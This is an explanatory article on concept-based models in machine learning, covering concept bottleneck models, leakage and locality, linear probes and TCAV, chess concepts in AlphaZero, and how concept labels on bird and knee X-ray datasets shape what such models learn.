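# Concept-based models and whether their learned representations match human concepts

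## What a concept-based model is, and what it means for it to match human concepts

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that bases its predictions on concepts, which are properties that people can name and judge present or absent in an input, such as "bone spur" in an X-ray or "black wing" in a photograph of a bird. Most image-recognition networks turn pixels into an answer through intermediate numbers that have no agreed meaning. In a concept-based model, some of these numbers are named after concepts, so a person can read them, compare them with the image and overwrite the wrong ones. This is useful only if a number named "bone spur" tracks bone spurs, and researchers have disagreed since the early 2020s about how often such numbers match their names.

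*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named the best-known design. In its example, a radiologist grading the severity of knee osteoarthritis with a model's help wants to know whether the model would still predict severe arthritis if it had not detected a bone spur in the X-ray. With an end-to-end network, which is trained to predict the grade directly from the X-ray, she has no way to check, because no component of the network represents the spur. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts a fixed list of concepts and then predicts the grade from those predictions alone, so she can change the model's prediction for the spur and see whether the grade changes.

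### From the X-ray to the grade

A CBM consists of two functions. The concept encoder *g* takes the input *x*, here the pixels of the X-ray, and returns *k* numbers, one per concept. The label predictor *f* takes those *k* numbers and returns the answer, so the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)). The model is called a "bottleneck" because *f* receives no other information about the X-ray.

In the knee model, the image has 512 by 512 pixels and *k* is 10. Koh and colleagues took ResNet-18, a standard image network already trained on everyday photographs, retrained its last twelve convolutional layers on knee images, and added a layer with ten outputs. One output grades bone spurs on the inner side of the thigh bone, another grades the narrowing of the joint space on that side, and so on. A small three-layer network, *f*, then turns the ten scores into a severity grade between 0 and 3. Suppose that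 for one patient the scores for spurs and narrowing are high and *f* returns 2.7. The radiologist changes the spur scores to the value for "none", keeps the other scores, and runs *f* again. If it now returns 1.9, she knows that the model would have predicted a milder grade without the spurs.

An intervention replaces a concept's predicted value with one that a person supplies, then recomputes the model's answer. It can answer a what-if question like hers or correct an error, as when she sees that the supposed spur is an artefact of the image. In both cases she changes a number in the model, not the knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might correlate closely with arthritis without causing it. A CBM could still predict the grade from swelling, and correcting a wrong swelling score could improve the prediction, even though reducing the swelling would not affect the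 arthritis.

Other ways of adding concepts to a network lose this property. If a network predicts concepts and grade side by side from the same X-ray, overwriting a concept does not change the grade. If the label predictor receives the X-ray as well as the concepts, it has a side channel, meaning that information can reach it without passing through the named concepts. After a spur score is corrected, the predictor may still receive conflicting information about that spur through the side channel. Other methods search a network for concepts after it has been trained. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) contrasts these with the CBM, which reserves one neuron for each concept from the start and therefore needs concept labels in its training data.

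### Origins

The two-stage design was in use before it was named. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) built a system to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 separate classifiers for describable traits such as "eyeglasses" and "curly hair", scored each face on all of them, and had a final classifier compare the two lists of scores. This cut the error rate on a standard set of uncontrolled photographs by about 24% relative to the best earlier system, even though the trait classifiers' accuracy ranged from 64% for wavy hair to 95% for smiling. Because many facial cues are hard to describe concisely, they also built classifiers that scored how closely a mouth or nose resembled that of a reference person. The two kinds together cut the error by about 32%. The extra gain is an early sign that a list of nameable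 properties can leave out something the task needs.

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, used a layer of attributes to recognise kinds of animal that the system had no training images of. They started from a table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with 50 kinds of animal, and collected more than 30,000 images of those animals. A system that can detect the attributes can recognise a new kind of animal by matching what it detects to that animal's row in the table.

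End-to-end neural networks soon overtook such systems, which left the impression that naming the intermediate steps reduces accuracy. But in 2020, Koh and colleagues' best CBM came within three percentage points of an end-to-end network on bird species and slightly beat one on knee X-rays. Research on these models grew slowly at first. *What's in the Bottle?*, a May 2026 survey by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, reviewed two papers each from 2020 and 2021, then 6, 11, 33 and 50 from 2022 to 2025. More than 80% of the papers deal only with images.

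### The knees and the birds

The knee X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. The 36,369 data points cover 4,172 patients, and each is one knee at one of five visits. The model predicts the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the standard radiological measure of severity, which Koh and colleagues reduced to four levels. Radiologists had also recorded 18 features more specific than this grade. Koh and colleagues dropped eight, such as cysts, that were absent in at least 95% of the training data. The remaining ten, which are graded rather than yes-or-no, are bone spurs and sclerosis (hardening of the bone) at four sites each, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides.

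How these labels were made matters when a model's predictions differ from them. Two radiologists read the overall grade and the joint-space narrowing, with a procedure for settling certain disagreements, but a single reader assessed the other features. Nobody assessed the other features for participants who never reached grade 2 in either knee, and the version of the dataset that Koh and colleagues used records those features as absent.

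CUB, short for Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers rather than birders marked 312 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, with one worker per annotation. They were inconsistent, and one might call a belly red where another would call it rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If workers marked black wings on more than half of the crows, every crow was labelled "black wing". They then kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species.

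The vote makes the labels less noisy but erases differences between birds of the same species. A juvenile, a female whose plumage differs from the male's, and a bird whose wing is out of view all receive the labels of their species. Because the species determines all 112 labels, a network could in principle score perfectly on leg colour by recognising the species, without detecting the leg.

### Four meanings of "match"

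The claim that a model's leg-colour score matches the human concept of leg colour may mean only that the score agrees with the label a person gives. It may also mean that the score depends on the leg, that it conveys nothing apart from leg colour, or that changing it changes the predicted species as a birder would expect. Agreement with the labels does not guarantee the other three. One example is the CBM that Koh and colleagues trained on CUB with a joint objective, which penalises errors in the concepts and the species together.

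Concept accuracy measures how often a model's predicted concepts agree with the labels. The joint model gets about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, while a model that always answered "absent" would get about 10% wrong, because absent attributes outnumber present ones by roughly nine to one. Koh and colleagues use concept accuracy to estimate how closely predicted and true concepts align, but they caution that a model that relies on spurious correlations can also score well on a skewed validation set.

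*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) calls dependence on the right part of the input "locality". It defines a concept's local region as a minimal set of input features that suffices to predict the concept fully. For "red fruit", this region is the pixels of the fruit. If the concept's score moves when only the bowl changes, it violates locality, no matter how often the score is correct.

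Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, examined bird models built to Koh and colleagues' design. They used saliency maps, which shade each pixel by its influence on a score, on images where the models had predicted the concept correctly. For leg colour, none of the mapping methods they tried highlighted the leg, and for wing pattern, the maps covered the entire bird. An encoder trained only on the concepts did no better than the jointly trained one. Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks, so the maps alone are weak evidence. Raman and colleagues used a more direct test, in which they altered the input outside the concept's local region and recorded whether the prediction changed. Many concept-based models used in practice also failed this test.

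Leakage is information in a concept's representation beyond what the true concept label contains. A score can satisfy locality and still leak, since a score computed from the leg alone might also convey the leg's length. Margeloiu and colleagues tested for leakage on the knees by training models with a single concept each. The joint models predicted the grade with a root-mean-square error of 0.44 to 0.50 grade points, depending on the concept, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for predictors given the concept's true value. If a score predicts the grade better than the concept's true value does, it must contain information beyond the concept. The evidence for the birds is less direct. The concepts that mattered to the joint model's species predictions corresponded only loosely (an R² of 0.24) to those that mattered to a predictor given the true labels.

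The joint bird model also did not respond properly to correction. When Koh and colleagues replaced predicted attributes with true ones, species accuracy rose for a model whose two parts they had trained separately, but not for the joint model. The interface may be partly responsible. The joint predictor takes unbounded scores rather than probabilities, so the experimenters had to choose scores to stand for "present" and "absent", and they used the 95th and 5th percentiles of the scores in training. A version that passed on probabilities responded better to corrections, but its species error was 22.4% instead of 19.9%. A failed intervention therefore does not prove that a concept has acquired the wrong meaning.

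Researchers have not agreed on how to check whether a model's concepts match human concepts, beyond measuring agreement with labels. Knab and colleagues call the link between a concept score and the concept's presence in the input "grounding". They note that comparatively few papers examine grounding, and that no standard protocol for measuring grounding or leakage had emerged by 2026.

### Soft scores, hard scores and missing concepts

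The label predictor can receive concepts in soft or hard form. A soft concept is a continuous score, usually the model's confidence that the concept is present. A hard concept is that score rounded to present or absent. Most published CBMs use soft concepts. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) explains that soft concepts leak information because the score depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent", so it also carries some information about where the input sits among the data. Two X-rays with spur scores of 0.7 and 0.95 both count as showing a spur, but the label predictor can use the difference between the scores.

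Researchers disagree about whether rounding eliminates leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) treats hard CBMs as free of leakage by definition, because the encoder learns the concepts independently of the task and rounding removes any other information from the scores. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) likewise counts as leakage only the information that soft scores add to hard ones. However, in experiments on images of handwritten digits, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the data than one might expect, and concluded that leakage may be a problem in any form of representation.

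The disagreement is partly about what leakage is measured against. A rounded prediction can still leak when compared with the true label, because its mistakes may follow a pattern. For example, an encoder that outputs "spur" for severely arthritic knees without spurs passes on information about severity through its spur prediction.

Leakage gets worse when the set of concepts is incomplete. A set is complete if, once the concepts are known, the input gives no further information about the answer (*y* ⊥ *x* | *c*). Mahinpei and colleagues built an artificial task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, in which the answer is "yes" when at least two of them hold, and then withheld one concept. A network given the true values of the other two reached an AUC of 0.875 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), while a jointly trained CBM with just those two concepts reached 0.999. Information about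 the missing concept had leaked into both of the CBM's concept scores, each of which predicted that concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

The knee task is a favourable case, since radiologists use these features to assign the grade. Margeloiu and colleagues' predictor erred by 0.16 grade points when given all ten true values, compared with 0.44 when given the encoder's scores. Most of the error therefore comes from reading the X-ray rather than from gaps in the list. The 0.16 probably makes the list look somewhat more complete than it is, because features that nobody assessed count as absent, and they went unassessed only in people whose grades had stayed low. Few tasks have labels defined by a known set of features. Builders rarely know the complete set in advance, as Knab and colleagues observe, and a very long list includes redundant concepts and is hard to interpret.

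## Looking for human concepts in networks that were not taught them

A CBM needs concept labels for its training data, and most existing networks were trained without them. It would take less work to look for concepts in an existing network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. If an ordinary knee-grading network already separates X-rays with bone spurs from X-rays without them, nobody needs to train that concept into it. A builder therefore has to decide first whether to train concepts into the network or look for them after training.

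### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one concept from a network's activations. To make one for bone spurs, a researcher collects X-rays that radiologists have labelled for spurs, runs them through the trained network, and records the activations at one layer as a vector *z* for each X-ray. Without changing the network, she then fits a weight for each activation and a constant *b* so that the weighted sum *w*·*z* + *b* predicts the label, and she tests the predictions on X-rays not used in the fitting.

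Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful classifier could learn to detect the spur from almost any encoding of the X-ray, so we would learn little about the network from its success. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) added two controls. They trained the same kind of probe on the raw input, and they trained probes to predict random numbers instead of a concept. A layer's activations are computed from the input, so they cannot contain more information about a concept than the input does. If a probe does better on the activations than on the raw input, the network has put the concept into a form that a weighted sum can pick up.

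A probe may predict a concept from a network's activations even if the network does not use that concept. Lee and colleagues note that the probe is trained independently of the network, so it may detect only a correlation. Suppose a network grades knees by joint-space narrowing alone. A probe might still predict bone spurs fairly well from its activations, because arthritic knees tend to have both.

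### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, went further and tested whether a network's answer responds to the concept. Their running example is whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras. An analyst gathers pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector (CAV) is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side, in the same direction as the weight vector *w* of a linear probe for stripes.

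The analyst then takes a photograph of a zebra and calculates whether a tiny step along the CAV would raise the network's score for "zebra". If *h* is that score as a function of the activations *z*, and *v* is the CAV scaled to length one, the sensitivity is the directional derivative ∇*h*(*z*)·*v*. The TCAV score (from "testing with CAVs") is the share of zebra photographs for which this sensitivity is positive. A TCAV score of 0.9 means a tiny step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score in nine photographs out of ten.

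Even two random sets of pictures yield a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. In one layer of a standard image classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but this test eliminated it.

They also checked the scores against a case where they knew roughly what the networks relied on. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed in each picture, and varied how often the word was correct. They then tested the networks on pictures without words to see how much each relied on the image. All four relied mainly on the image for cabs, while for cucumbers, networks trained with less accurate words relied on the image more. The TCAV scores followed both patterns. When fifty crowdworkers used saliency maps for two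 of the networks to judge whether the image or the word mattered more, they were right only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

A CAV is defined by its example pictures, which may have more in common than the concept's name suggests. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector built from photographs of "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, perhaps because of the suits in the photographs. A high TCAV score for "CEO" could therefore mean that the network is responding to clothing. The score also counts only the sign of the sensitivity, so a concept that barely affects the answer can score as high as one that dominates it.

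### Probes against bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues trained linear probes to predict concepts from end-to-end networks for their two tasks, then compared the results with the concept predictions of their CBMs. On the knee X-rays, the best probe had a root-mean-square error of 0.68 per concept and an average correlation of 0.72 with the true values, compared with 0.53 and 0.84 for the CBMs. On the birds, the probes got 9% of the attributes wrong and the CBMs 3%. Most attributes are absent from most birds, so the F1 score, which gives no credit for correct "absent" answers, is more informative. It was 0.77 for the probes and 0.92 for the CBMs.

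Koh and colleagues concluded that builders who know which concepts practitioners use should train the model on those concepts. The X-ray result supports this well, because they probed the network after every block of layers and reported the best probe. The bird result supports it less well, because they probed only the fully connected layer, and a probe on an earlier layer might have done better.

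A probe's failure does not show that the information is missing from the network. The bird network held the attributes in some form, because it identified the species correctly in 82.5% of the photographs and the species determines all 112 labels. Looking up the attributes of the species it named would give every label correctly for those photographs. This lookup would do as badly as the probes only if it got more than half of the attributes wrong whenever the species was wrong, which is unlikely when a network confuses similar birds.

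### Why a readable concept is hard to edit

Even a perfect probe would not let the radiologist ask her what-if question about the spur. To change the reading from "spur" to "no spur", she has to change the activations so that *w*·*z* falls, and infinitely many changes do that. They all affect the spur reading in the same way but affect the rest of the network's computation differently.

Stepping backwards along the spur's own vector *v*, the obvious choice, can also change the readings of other concepts. A step of size ε along *v* shifts the reading of a concept with weight vector *u* by ε(*u*·*v*), which is zero only if the two vectors are perpendicular. Kim and colleagues report that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have vectors that are far from perpendicular. The network may also hold information about the spur that the probe missed, and later layers can still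 use it. McGrath and colleagues point out that a large step may also produce activations unlike any that occur in practice, causing the later layers to produce meaningless outputs.

In a CBM, the radiologist at least knows which number to overwrite, although the other scores may still leak information about the spur.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Networks for X-rays and birds learn from labels that people chose, so it would not be surprising if they picked up human concepts. DeepMind's program AlphaZero is a stricter test because it learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. When its network is combined with a search through possible moves, it plays at a superhuman level.

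McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They defined a concept as any function that a person can compute from a board position. They wrote 116 such functions, for features such as forks, pins and pawn structure, and took others from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. For each concept, they trained probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training.

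Many concepts became readable as AlphaZero trained, often from around step 32,000 of a million. From the tenth layer onwards, the probes predicted Stockfish's overall assessment of a position with an *r*² above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Probes could also detect whether the opponent threatened checkmate, more accurately in later layers. A second training run produced similar results.

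Other concepts were barely readable, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. McGrath and colleagues suspect this is partly because the probe had to rely on few activations, while pawns are spread over the board. Some concepts, such as threats and material imbalance, were easiest to read in an early layer and much harder later. A researcher who probes only the last layer would miss them, which is a reason for caution about the single-layer result on birds.

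McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's assessment was furthest off. In twelve of these, the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function does not need to allow for half-finished exchanges of pieces, because its search follows them to the end, but AlphaZero's network does. The network had thus learned an assessment close to the human-written one, but the two differed in one recognisable kind of position. McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes measure only correlation, and that the network may represent a confounder instead of the human concept.

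Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people do not have. They began with positions where two versions of the program, of different strength, preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play the search chose with lines it rejected. They then looked for a vector *v* with *v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ at every step, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations along the chosen and rejected lines. Of the vectors that met this condition, they took the one with the smallest sum of absolute entries, which favours vectors that involve few activations.

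They first tried a version of the method on concepts with known labels. On unseen examples at one late layer, the inequalities held 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. They then pushed the network's activations towards the vector for a strategic theme, and the network solved more puzzles on that theme. Unlike probe accuracy alone, this is evidence that the network uses that direction, though the push may also have changed other things.

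Two filters then reduced the unlabelled vectors to candidates for new concepts. The first kept only vectors that could be taught. Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right move in the concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6% of the vectors. They then tried to reconstruct each remaining vector from the activations of human games and from those of AlphaZero's games, and dropped the 27.1% for which AlphaZero's games did not consistently give the better fit.

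Four grandmasters took part in a test of whether people could learn the remaining concepts. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42%, 33 to 58%, 25 to 42% and 38 to 44%. Each phase had only four puzzles per concept, so the smallest gain was a single puzzle, and the new puzzles may have differed in difficulty. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The results suggest that the players learned something, but there is too little data to say how much.

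The new concepts were partly familiar. One had strong statistical links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, yet it led to a pawn advance in front of White's own king that a grandmaster called "not natural". Schut and colleagues conjecture that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant in a position. If so, researchers could find every concept on a human list in a network and still miss how the network combines them.

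### Language and vision models in 2025 and 2026

Studies of recent models often use "representation" to mean either the activations inside a model or a structure inferred from its answers. A model could answer as people do but compute its answers quite differently.

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features without concept labels. They distinguished two ways the features of two models can correspond. In "translation", one model's features are enough to reconstruct the other's activations for the same input. In "concept consistency", the individual features match one to one. The two are equivalent in theory under certain conditions, but training for one did not reliably produce the other. Two networks can therefore have similar activations overall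 without sharing concepts.

Dhimoila and colleagues also tested whether people's judgments matched their alignment score. Participants saw the images that most strongly activated a feature in one domain, then chose which of two sets of images belonged to the corresponding feature in another. The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times as high for features with high alignment scores as for features with low ones, and 2.75 times as high as for features from a control without alignment training. So people can see the agreement that the score measures. But the study only compares models or types of data, and two models may share a feature that matches no concept people have a name for.

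In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) make a more direct comparison with human concepts. They found features inside Google's Gemma language models that correlate with dimensions along which people rate words, such as "sensorimotor" and "social". Strengthening these features made the models produce more properties of the corresponding kind. However, these dimensions are far broader than "bone spur", so the finding provides little evidence about whether finer concepts match.

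Chlapanis and colleagues based their main experiments on models' answers. They asked 21 language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to list properties of abstract words such as "justice", and sorted the properties into categories that psychologists had used for human answers. No model's category profile correlated with the human one above 0.37, whereas two groups of people would be expected to reach about 0.97. The models listed more word associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states, and larger models did not do reliably better. The match with people was much closer when the models rated words on given dimensions. The best model then reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better.

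Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, also relied on models' answers rather than their activations. They asked 77 open-weight models which of two objects was more similar to a third, collected 35,000 judgments from each, and used these to build a map of 128 objects for each model, which they compared with a map built from human judgments. Models tuned to follow instructions matched the human map better, though they may simply be better at doing the task as asked. The number of parameters made little difference. Studdiford and colleagues avoided activations because no general method identifies which parts of different models hold comparable knowledge. Anyone who wants to read concepts out of a new model faces the same difficulty.

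### When reading out is enough

Probes and CAVs are useful for checking whether a trained model has learned a particular concept. They need few examples (Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept in one case) and can test for concepts that nobody thought of during training. A fixed list of human concepts would defeat the purpose for a system such as AlphaZero, whose useful concepts may have no names yet. However, a network may still have a concept that a probe fails to find, and even when a probe succeeds, a separate test is needed to show whether the network uses the concept.

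Finding a concept in a network does not by itself provide a way to change how the network uses it. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. For the mildest grade of disease, the TCAV score was high for a type of aneurysm that normally indicates a more severe grade, and the network did often grade mild cases too severely. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less importance, but TCAV offered no way to do so. In a CBM she could overwrite the model's aneurysm score, but someone would first have to label aneurysms in the training photographs.

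## Choosing concepts, labelling examples and training the model

To build a CBM as Koh and colleagues did in 2020, a team lists the concepts, labels every training example for each one, and trains a network on the labelled examples. The list and the labels determine what counts as a correct concept score, because the network is trained to reproduce the labels, whatever they record.

### Drawing up the list

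Concepts are easiest to choose when experts already use them for the task. Radiologists grade arthritis by looking for bone spurs and narrowed joints, so Koh and colleagues could take their knee concepts from clinical practice. Forest, Rombach and Fink (2024), in *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models*, took theirs from engine maintenance. Their models estimate from sensor readings how much longer an aircraft engine will run, and each concept records whether one component, such as the fan or the high-pressure turbine, is faulty. They reason that the life left in an engine depends on the condition of its parts, and that a maintenance crew can act on a named part. They tested the models on simulated engines. They point out that nobody continuously monitors the exact state of a real engine's parts, though mechanics can record which part failed, and how, during repairs.

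If no profession has an agreed list of concepts, a builder can ask people to suggest some. Koh and colleagues cite a 2015 system by Cheng and Bernstein, who asked crowdworkers for concepts that distinguish pairs of examples. Models trained on these concepts could recognise the artist of a painting or tell honest reviews from deceptive ones.

A concept also has to be detectable in the input. The knee dataset records joint-space narrowing with values such as 1.2 and 1.4, where the decimals stand for change over time. A single X-ray can't show that change, so Koh and colleagues removed the decimals. They also excluded rare features such as cysts, because there were too few positive examples to learn from and including these features made the predicted grades worse.

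Dropping rare concepts discards useful information. Koh and colleagues kept only the 112 bird attributes that were typical of at least ten species. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) reports a later study in which people described some of the same photographs, and a substantial part of what they described fell under attributes that this filter removes. An attribute shared by only three species may also be the one a birder would use to identify them.

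Researchers sometimes adapt the prediction task to the concepts. In the knee X-ray data that Koh and colleagues used, most features were not assessed in people who never reached grade 2, so the concept labels cannot separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees. Koh and colleagues merged the two grades, and their X-ray results apply to this easier task. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) used a dataset of chest X-rays labelled for 14 observations. It used "No Finding" as the label to predict and the other 13 observations as concepts, so the answer follows almost directly from the concepts.

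### Labelling the photograph or the species

The knee labels describe individual X-rays, so two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels. The bird labels are majority votes over each species, so all photographs of a species get the same labels. If workers marked "striped breast" on most photographs of a sparrow species, a photograph that shows the bird from behind gets that label too.

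The label may well be true of the bird, but the photograph shows no stripes, so the encoder has to infer the breast pattern from features that indicate the species. A CBM is supposed to do the reverse and use the breast pattern to predict the species.

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) gives an example with black terns. Most photographs of the species show black underparts, but a minority show white ones. A model trained on majority-vote labels tended to predict black underparts even for the birds with white ones, and this wrong colour led it to the right species. If it had predicted the actual colour, it could have misidentified the species.

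In October 2026, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues compared the two kinds of label in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. The worker's label for a photograph agreed with the species label on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the labels that workers had marked as "definitely" right raised this to just 84%. Saralajew and colleagues attribute the disagreement to parts that are out of view, variation within a species, and workers' mistakes. In one photograph that shows only a bird's head, the worker had marked attributes of the body and tail.

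They conclude that an encoder relying only on the evidence in each photograph would match the species labels about 82% of the time, and that a much higher rate requires cues to the species. Koh and colleagues' bird models reached about 97%. The conclusion is somewhat too strong, because part of the 18% disagreement is worker error. Where a worker mistook rufous for red, an encoder that detects the correct colour will match the species label. Restricting the comparison to confident workers does not show how common such errors are, since confident workers can be wrong. An encoder relying only on visible evidence could therefore score above 82%, though probably not 97%, given how often parts are hidden.

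Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers to name the species from the workers' labels for each photograph. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, while the reported accuracy of widely used concept-based models is over 70%. The researchers treat 37.5% as a reference point, not a limit, because the labels are noisy and yes-or-no labels leave out gradations visible in the photographs. The test would be pointless with labels shared by every bird of a species, because a lookup table would then name every bird correctly.

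A concept accuracy of 97% on this benchmark therefore shows that a model can reproduce the typical description of a species, but it is weak evidence that the "striped breast" score responds to a striped breast in the image. The knee labels do not have this problem because a radiologist assigned them to the X-ray itself.

### Annotators who are wrong or unsure

Labelling each photograph separately introduces more human error. To study this error, Collins and colleagues had 89 crowdworkers each label two bird photographs on all 28 groups of attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, which produced 4,984 labels. The workers gave probabilities instead of a single answer, so someone unsure between two beak shapes could put 70% on one and 30% on the other.

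Most workers were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the options they gave a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time. Their calibration looks better than it is because many answers were easy zeros for colours that few birds have, such as purple. A few workers were very poorly calibrated, and the group underestimated small probabilities and overestimated large ones. People who saw the same photograph often disagreed, especially about wing shape and wing pattern. The study probably exaggerates the errors. Collins and colleagues judged the answers against species averages, so a worker who accurately described an unusual bird counted as wrong. About half of the photographs were also ones that existing models had misclassified.

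Most datasets give labellers no way to record such doubts. The workers who originally labelled the bird images could mark a label as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", but nobody knows what probability a worker meant by "probably", or whether the doubt concerned every wing colour or only two similar ones. The chest X-ray dataset has an "uncertain" label. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* recoded it as absent, which teaches the model to treat unclear findings as absent ones, while Collins and colleagues recoded it as 0.5. When Collins and colleagues varied the value, it made little difference in training, partly because only about 5% of the labels were uncertain. It mattered much more when they used the labels to correct a trained model's concepts, because entering uncertain findings as absent made the corrections less effective.

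Wrong concept labels in training can make a model nearly useless while its average concept accuracy stays fairly high. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped a random share of the concept labels used to train a bird model. With unaltered labels, the model's accuracy was 74.3% for species and 96.5% for concepts. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered species accuracy by 16.6 points. Flipping 40% lowered it to 4.0%, but concept accuracy, averaged over 112 concepts, was still 85.4%.

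The damage is concentrated in some of the concepts, so the average obscures it. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell to about 40% for roughly a quarter of the concepts and stayed near 99% for the others. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the answer were among those whose accuracy fell. Flipping 30% of the concept labels lowered performance by 9.4 points on a dataset of animals, compared with 51 points on the birds.

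*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) found a similar pattern, with large drops on every dataset except the animals. It proposes a different concept loss, which preserved the concept predictions better. Park and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for network weights where small changes do little harm. This raised species accuracy by 4.7 points with clean labels and 3.9 with 20% flipped, but only 1.0 with 40% flipped.

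Workers confuse red with rufous far more readily than red with blue, so real mistakes differ from random flips. These figures therefore show how sensitive CBMs are to bad labels but don't measure the effect of real mistakes. They help explain why builders keep using the majority vote, which removes much of the noise and makes species predictions far more accurate, even though the resulting label may describe something the photograph does not show.

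### A worked example

Take an invented knee model with three yes-or-no concepts and a linear label predictor:

grade = 0.3 + 1.0 × spur + 1.2 × narrowing + 0.5 × sclerosis

A knee with none of the three gets 0.3, and a knee with all three gets 3.0. For one X-ray, call it A, the encoder computes a logit (a score that can take any value) for each concept: 2.2 for spur, 1.4 for narrowing and −2.2 for sclerosis. The sigmoid function, σ(*ℓ*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*ℓ*)), turns these into probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.10. The label predictor then returns 0.3 + 0.90 + 0.96 + 0.05 = 2.21. A radiologist can see that narrowing contributed 0.96 grade points and the spur 0.90. If the builder had rounded the probabilities first, the predictor would have returned 0.3 + 1.0 + 1.2 = 2.5.

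### Three ways to train

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. In the table, *x* is the input, *c* the true concept labels and *y* the true answer. The loss *L*_C is the total penalty for errors across all the concepts, and *L*_Y is the penalty for errors in the answer. Each scheme minimises the sum of these losses over the training examples.

| Scheme | Loss for the concept encoder *g* | Loss for the label predictor *f* |
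|---|---|---|
| Independent | *L*_C(*g*(*x*), *c*) | *L*_Y(*f*(*c*), *y*) |
| Sequential | *L*_C(*g*(*x*), *c*) | *L*_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*), with *g* already fixed |
| Joint | *L*_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ *L*_C(*g*(*x*), *c*) | the same loss, minimised together with *g* |

For yes-or-no concepts, *L*_C is usually the cross-entropy. It equals −ln *p* if the concept is present and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is absent, where *p* is the predicted probability of "present". Koh and colleagues gave extra weight to the "present" labels of the birds, because otherwise the network could have kept the loss low by predicting "absent" most of the time.

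In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concepts, so it does not encounter the encoder's mistakes until the finished model is in use. In the bird dataset, it also has very little to learn from, because every bird of a species has the same concept labels. However many photographs there are, it trains on only 200 different lists of concepts.

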